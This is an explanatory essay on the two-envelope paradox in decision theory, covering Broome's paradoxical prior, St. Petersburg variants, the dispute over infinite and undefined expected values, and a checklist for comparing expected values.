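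This is consistent with the diagnosis about variables, which explains why each calculation suits its own procedure. The disagreement is over how much the puzzle leaves open. Restall, in *Thoughts*, points out that "ought to switch" is ambiguous between what is best given the actual procedure and what is best given what you know about it. Suppose somebody puts $20 in one envelope and then tosses a coin to decide whether to put $40 or $10 in the other. If you know that you hold the first envelope, you should swap. If you picked arbitrarily and are equally likely to hold either, each is worth ¼ × ($20 + $20 + $10 + $40) = $22.50, so swapping makes no difference, even though a coin toss determined the amount in one of them.

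Priest and Restall advise indifference if you don't know the procedure, since one procedure favours swapping, one favours keeping and one favours neither. This advice depends on which procedures are listed. The $20 example is already a fourth, and one could invent infinitely many more. You cannot give equal probabilities to infinitely many procedures any more than to infinitely many amounts.

You can justify being indifferent between the envelopes without listing the possibilities. For any situation in which the other envelope has the higher expected value, there is a matching one in which the same person filled the envelopes in the same way but you picked the other envelope. Because your pick was arbitrary, you should consider the two situations equally likely, so they cancel out. This is a good reason to be indifferent, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the seven steps, which is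 the harder part of the puzzle.

### One mistake or many?

In *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, the economist Aris Spanos (2025) blames the error on how the random variables are set up. He argues that "the amount in your envelope is x" covers two different unknown values, θ and 2θ, so the usual table giving the other envelope x/2 or 2x does not describe a genuine probability distribution. If you list the values as θ and 2θ from the start, both envelopes have an expected value of 1.5θ. This is the calculation in terms of S, and his argument is close to the objection that A changes its value between the cases. Spanos goes too far when he adds that looking inside makes no difference, since it makes a difference of $25.60 in the bounded example.

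Gill doubts that there is a single bad step because the argument can be read as an attempt to calculate either E(B) or E(B | A). On the first reading, the weights are right and the values are wrong, while on the second, the values are right and the weights are wrong. Steps 6 and 7 do not fit together, and nobody can say which one the writer should correct.

This is a fair point about the wording, but it is less damaging to a unified explanation than it sounds. By Gill's own theorem, the amount in your envelope is never independent of whether it is the smaller one. On either reading, the switching argument ignores this dependence. Large amounts are more often the larger of the two, at least on average, which explains both why 2A and A/2 should not have equal weight at every amount and why A should not have the same average when it is the smaller amount as when it is the larger.

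## When the expected amounts are infinite

You can take full account of this dependence and still find that the other envelope looks better whatever amount yours holds. The philosopher John Broome published a simple example in 1995. Its probabilities add up to 1, so the objection to improper priors doesn't apply.

### Broome's example

Speaks describes a way to produce Broome's prior. Someone takes a biased coin that lands heads two times out of three and tosses it until it lands tails. S is $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. S is therefore 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each amount is two thirds as likely as the one before. The person then puts S in one envelope and 2S in the other, and you pick one as usual.

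Suppose your envelope holds $4. Then S is either $4, which had probability 4/27, or $2, which had probability 6/27. Yours is therefore the larger amount with probability 3/5, and the other envelope is worth 2/5 × $8 + 3/5 × $2 = $4.40. The odds are the same for every amount a above $1, because S is always two thirds as likely to be a as to be a/2. So

E(B | A = a) = 2/5 × 2a + 3/5 × a/2 = 1.1a.

If your envelope holds $1, the other must hold $2. Step 6 of the switching argument is false here, since double and half are never equally likely, but you would still gain on average by swapping, whatever amount your envelope holds. Broome calls a prior with this property a *paradoxical distribution*.

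If your envelope holds a, swapping gains you a when S = a and loses you a/2 when S = a/2. The gain outweighs the loss on average only if P(S = a) is more than half of P(S = a/2), and Ackermans proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a prior to be paradoxical. So each time the amount doubles, its probability must fall by less than half. The amount multiplied by its probability therefore keeps growing, and E(S) is the sum of these products. In Broome's example they are 1/3, 4/9, 16/27 and so on, each a third larger than the last, so E(S) and the expected value of each envelope are infinite.

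### Why finite expected values rule this out

Chalmers proves more generally that the puzzle cannot arise when the expected values are finite. Swapping gains you S if you picked the smaller amount and loses you S if you picked the larger. These cases are equally likely, so the gains add ½E(S) to the average and the losses subtract ½E(S). Working out the expected gain for each amount in your envelope and then averaging the results only groups the same gains and losses differently. When E(S) is finite, they cancel, so swapping cannot be favourable at every amount. When E(S) is infinite, the subtraction is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the proof fails.

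The expected values can be finite even when the amounts have no upper limit. Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, give an example in which S is $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/3, $4 with probability 1/9, $8 with probability 1/27, and so on. Each envelope has an expected value of $3.75. Swapping is favourable if you hold $1 or $2 and unfavourable if you hold more. Weighted by probability, the gains are 1/4 of a dollar at $1 and 1/12 at $2, and the losses at higher amounts total 1/3, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

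Chalmers thought in his 1994 paper that this also dealt with the infinite case. With Broome's prior, you can derive both E(B) = 1.1E(A) and E(A) = 1.1E(B). These would contradict each other if E(A) and E(B) were finite and positive, but both are true if they are infinite. He later decided that he had resolved only the "numerical" paradox and not the "decision-theoretic" one. You still know that you would want to swap if you looked in your envelope, and it still seems to follow that you should swap now.

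### From "whatever I find" to "now"

That step cannot be valid in general. It would equally support keeping your envelope, since you would want to keep it whatever you found in the other one. Speaks uses this conflict to reject what he calls "inference from an unknown". Even if you know that some fact is true and that learning it would make an action rational, it doesn't follow that the action is rational before you learn it.

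In *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers (2002) gives an example that isolates the faulty step. For each envelope separately, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then puts in $2 if that took one toss, $4 if it took two, $8 if it took three, and so on. This is the much older St. Petersburg game. Its expected value is infinite because each possible payoff adds $1 to it: ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + ….

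Any amount you find in your envelope will be finite, while the other envelope still has an infinite expected value, so you would want to swap whatever you found. But before you look, the two envelopes are equally good. Separate coin tosses determine the two amounts, and neither is set at double or half the other, so this case doesn't involve the mistakes about A and about even chances. The only step that can be wrong is the one from "I would swap whatever I found" to "I should swap now". As Chalmers explains, any particular result will be disappointing when the expected value is infinite, so it makes sense to want another try once you know the result, but not before.

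The supplement on infinity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* presents the resulting solution as a dilemma. If the expected values are finite, the other envelope is not worth more on average for every amount yours might hold. If they are infinite, it can be, but it doesn't follow that the other envelope has a higher expected value overall, because both expected values are +∞.

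The ordinary principle of dominance survives, although Chalmers describes this as a failure of dominance reasoning. Under that principle, you should prefer an option that turns out better in every possible state of the world, but swapping often turns out worse. The principle that fails is what Ackermans calls Expectation Dominance, which requires only a higher expected value in each case. He also explains that the average of your expected gains at each amount is a poor guide because it measures how much you now expect to want to swap once you have looked, not how much you now expect to gain by swapping.

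### The same-expectation constraint with infinite values

With Broome's prior, the expected value of A is infinite whether your envelope holds the smaller or the larger amount. The switching argument therefore satisfies Schwitzgebel and Dever's same-expectation constraint, which it violates when the expected values are finite.

The calculation then gives E(B) = 1.25 × ∞, which is ∞, the same as E(A). This is true but gives you no reason to swap. You would have a reason only if you treated A as an ordinary number, for which 1.25A is more than A. Schwitzgebel and Dever say that their diagnosis assumes finite expected values and that infinite cases need different treatment. Ackermans's rule about units of measurement also excludes A here, because A's expected value is infinite.

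Replacing ∞ with a finer scale of infinite values would not separate two envelopes that have exactly the same chances of holding each amount. Such a scale would address a complaint in *Evaluating the Infinite*, an essay published by Forethought, that standard theories of summation have a single positive infinity, which makes all infinitely valuable things equal. But Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that no scale could give the St. Petersburg game a value. Anything worth more than every finite sum would be better than the game, because the game always pays a finite sum, and anything else would be worth less than the game.

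### Infinite and undefined

An infinite expected value E(A) is still definite, because its terms are all positive and their total grows without limit in whatever order you add them. But the expected gain from swapping, E(B − A), includes losses as well. If the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, the expected gain is undefined rather than infinite. In *Paradoxes For Probability*, Norton contrasts the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value, with the two-envelope puzzle, where the expected gain is undefined.

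Norton illustrates the problem with an infinite checkerboard that has +1 and −1 on alternate squares. If you pair each +1 with a neighbouring −1, the total is 0. If you add up each diagonal first, you get 1, −2, 3, −4, 5 and so on. You can then group these as 1 + (−2 + 3) + (−4 + 5) + …, which goes to infinity, or as (1 − 2) + (3 − 4) + …, which goes to minus infinity. Norton warns against dismissing the other methods just because pairing the squares may seem natural.

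With Broome's prior, the possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, are

1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + …

The 1/6 is the gain from swapping $1 for $2, and the −1/6 is the loss from swapping $2 for $1. Grouping the terms by the amount in your own envelope gives 1/6 + (−1/6 + 2/9) + (−2/9 + 8/27) + … Every group is positive, and the total is infinite. Grouping them by the amount in the other envelope makes every group negative.

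### Does one grouping give the right answer?

Clark and Shackel avoid the objection that this example's infinite gain is suspicious in itself by using a prior they credit to Robert Black. S is $1 with probability 1/6, and the probability of each later amount 2ⁿ is half the previous probability plus (¼)ⁿ, so $2 has probability 1/3 and $4 has probability 11/48. Each probability is more than half the previous one, so the prior is paradoxical. If you group the terms of the expected gain from switching by the amount in your envelope, they are 1/12, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 7/12 of a dollar, or about 58 cents.

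| Gains and losses grouped by | Broome's prior | Black's prior |
|---|---|---|
| The amount in your envelope | +∞ | +$0.58 |
| The amount in the other envelope | −∞ | −$0.58 |
| The total in both envelopes | $0 | $0 |

The envelopes still have infinite expected values, but Clark and Shackel point out that you can remove this distraction. Suppose you don't get to keep either envelope. If you decline to swap, you get nothing, and if you swap, you receive the gain or pay the loss. The puzzle is the same, but it no longer involves comparing two infinite values.

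Clark and Shackel think the correct answer is $0, because only the grouping by total preserves the symmetry of the puzzle at every stage of the addition. If you group by your own amount, then wherever you stop, you have counted one gain without the equally likely loss that matches it. If you stop after $4, for example, you have counted the gain from swapping $4 for $8 but not the loss from swapping $8 for $4.

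Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, object that standard decision theory doesn't group outcomes at all. It adds up each possible outcome's value times its probability, and the result counts as an expected value only if the series converges absolutely, meaning its total would still be finite if you ignored the minus signs. Otherwise, changing the order of the terms can change the total. The series for E(B − A) doesn't converge absolutely, so decision theory doesn't rank swapping against keeping. They also think the appeal to symmetry is circular. It wouldn't persuade anyone who preferred another grouping, and if symmetry shows that the envelopes are equally good, you don't need to add up a series.

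Clark and Shackel reply in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure* that ordinary convergence is enough and that calculating an expected value case by case is a standard technique. They think the real problem is to explain which way of dividing the cases is right when the answers differ, and that the explanation lies in how the amounts came about. They compare the standard puzzle with a variant in which somebody fills your envelope first and then uses a chance process to decide whether the other gets double or half that amount. They think you should swap envelopes in the variant, where the expected gain is 58 cents, but be indifferent in the standard puzzle.

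Meacham and Weisberg have the stronger argument. The possible outcomes have no particular order, so a figure that depends on the order cannot measure how good the gamble is. The variant is also a problem for Clark and Shackel. They choose the chances of double and half so that every pair of amounts has the same probability as in the standard puzzle. The probabilities explain why Ali should swap in cases where you should not, but here there is no such difference to explain. Clark and Shackel compare their appeal to causes with Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about whether to treat your choice as evidence of what a box contains. But your choice is neither a cause nor a sign of what the envelopes contain in either version of the envelope puzzle.

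They also disagree about the open version. Meacham and Weisberg advise swapping once you have looked, since only two outcomes are then possible and the expected gain is finite and positive. Clark and Shackel advise indifference unless you find $1. They imagine thousands of rounds in which two players each look in their own envelope and pay a fee to receive whatever the other's contains. The players cannot both profit if they do this every time, but that doesn't show that swapping $4 for a 2/5 chance of $8 and a 3/5 chance of $2 is a bad bet. Among the rounds in which you find $4, you gain 40 cents on average.

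Rare, enormous amounts dominate the overall result, so the long run is a poor guide to it. Norton explains, following the mathematician William Feller, that a person who plays the St. Petersburg game 2ⁿ times, for large n, will probably win about n dollars per game. The average therefore keeps rising without limit as the number of games increases. So the usual reason for maximizing expected value, that your average winnings should come close to it, doesn't apply.

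### The cost of wanting to swap whatever you find

Someone who follows Meacham and Weisberg's advice has consistent preferences at each moment, but can still lose money predictably. Suppose the amounts follow Broome's prior, and you may look in your envelope and then swap for a fee of 5 per cent of what you find. You expect to gain at least 10 per cent by swapping, so you always pay the fee. You end up with the other envelope, which was no better than yours before you looked, and you have lost the fee.

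Russell and Isaacs tell a similar story about Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her a ticket for a separate game plus $100 in exchange for hers. The trip to make the trade costs $50, which is less than the extra $100, so she goes. At the door she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid only $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

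Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose you divide the possibilities into a finite or countably infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case and better in some, the principle requires you to prefer it overall. Lin prefers the stranger's ticket given any result for her own, and her own given any result for the stranger's, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

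Chalmers thinks such examples show that principles like this one are false when there are infinitely many cases. Russell and Isaacs suspect that the preferences are at fault. The finite version of the principle is central to orthodox decision theory, and they argue that the main reasons for accepting it apply equally to the infinite version. People who violate either version can choose plans that are sure to do worse than an available alternative, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of a better-informed friend. In the two-envelope puzzle, a friend who had looked in your envelope would always advise you to swap, and one who had looked in the other would always advise you to keep yours.

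To avoid these problems, you would have to give up the assumption that each doubling of the money is twice as good. Russell and Isaacs show that your preferences must not allow an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, measured from some baseline. That restriction would rule out the infinite versions of the puzzle, but you could still make the original mistake with $10 and $20.

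But the restriction is hard to accept. Russell and Isaacs quote an example in which Methuselah prefers any chance of extra life, however small, to a sure dollar, if the extra life is long enough. This preference seems reasonable, but it lets someone construct a St. Petersburg game for him with years of life as prizes instead of dollars. Russell and Isaacs admit they don't know what to think.

### Checks on a comparison of expected values

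Even without settling that dispute, you can avoid relying on a comparison that has no meaning. Before you trust an argument that one option has the higher expected value, it is worth checking the following:

1. **Do the probabilities add up to 1?** Equal weights on infinitely many amounts do not.
2. **If the calculation uses a letter for an unknown amount, does that amount have the same finite expected value in every case?** With Broome's prior, A has the same expected value in both cases only because it is infinite in both.
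3. **Are the expected values of the options finite?** If both are infinite, comparing them doesn't show that either option is better, or that they are equally good. Suppose two envelopes contain the winnings from the same St. Petersburg game, and somebody adds $1 to one of them. Both have infinite expected values, but one is certain to hold $1 more. You should therefore look at the difference between the options.
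4. **Does the expected difference have a definite value?** Add up the gains and the losses separately. If at least one total is finite, you can subtract the losses from the gains. If both are infinite, any figure you get depends on how you grouped the terms.
5. **If an option looks better in each of infinitely many cases, does it still look better when you divide the cases differently?** In the two-envelope puzzle, dividing them by what the other envelope holds reverses the advice.
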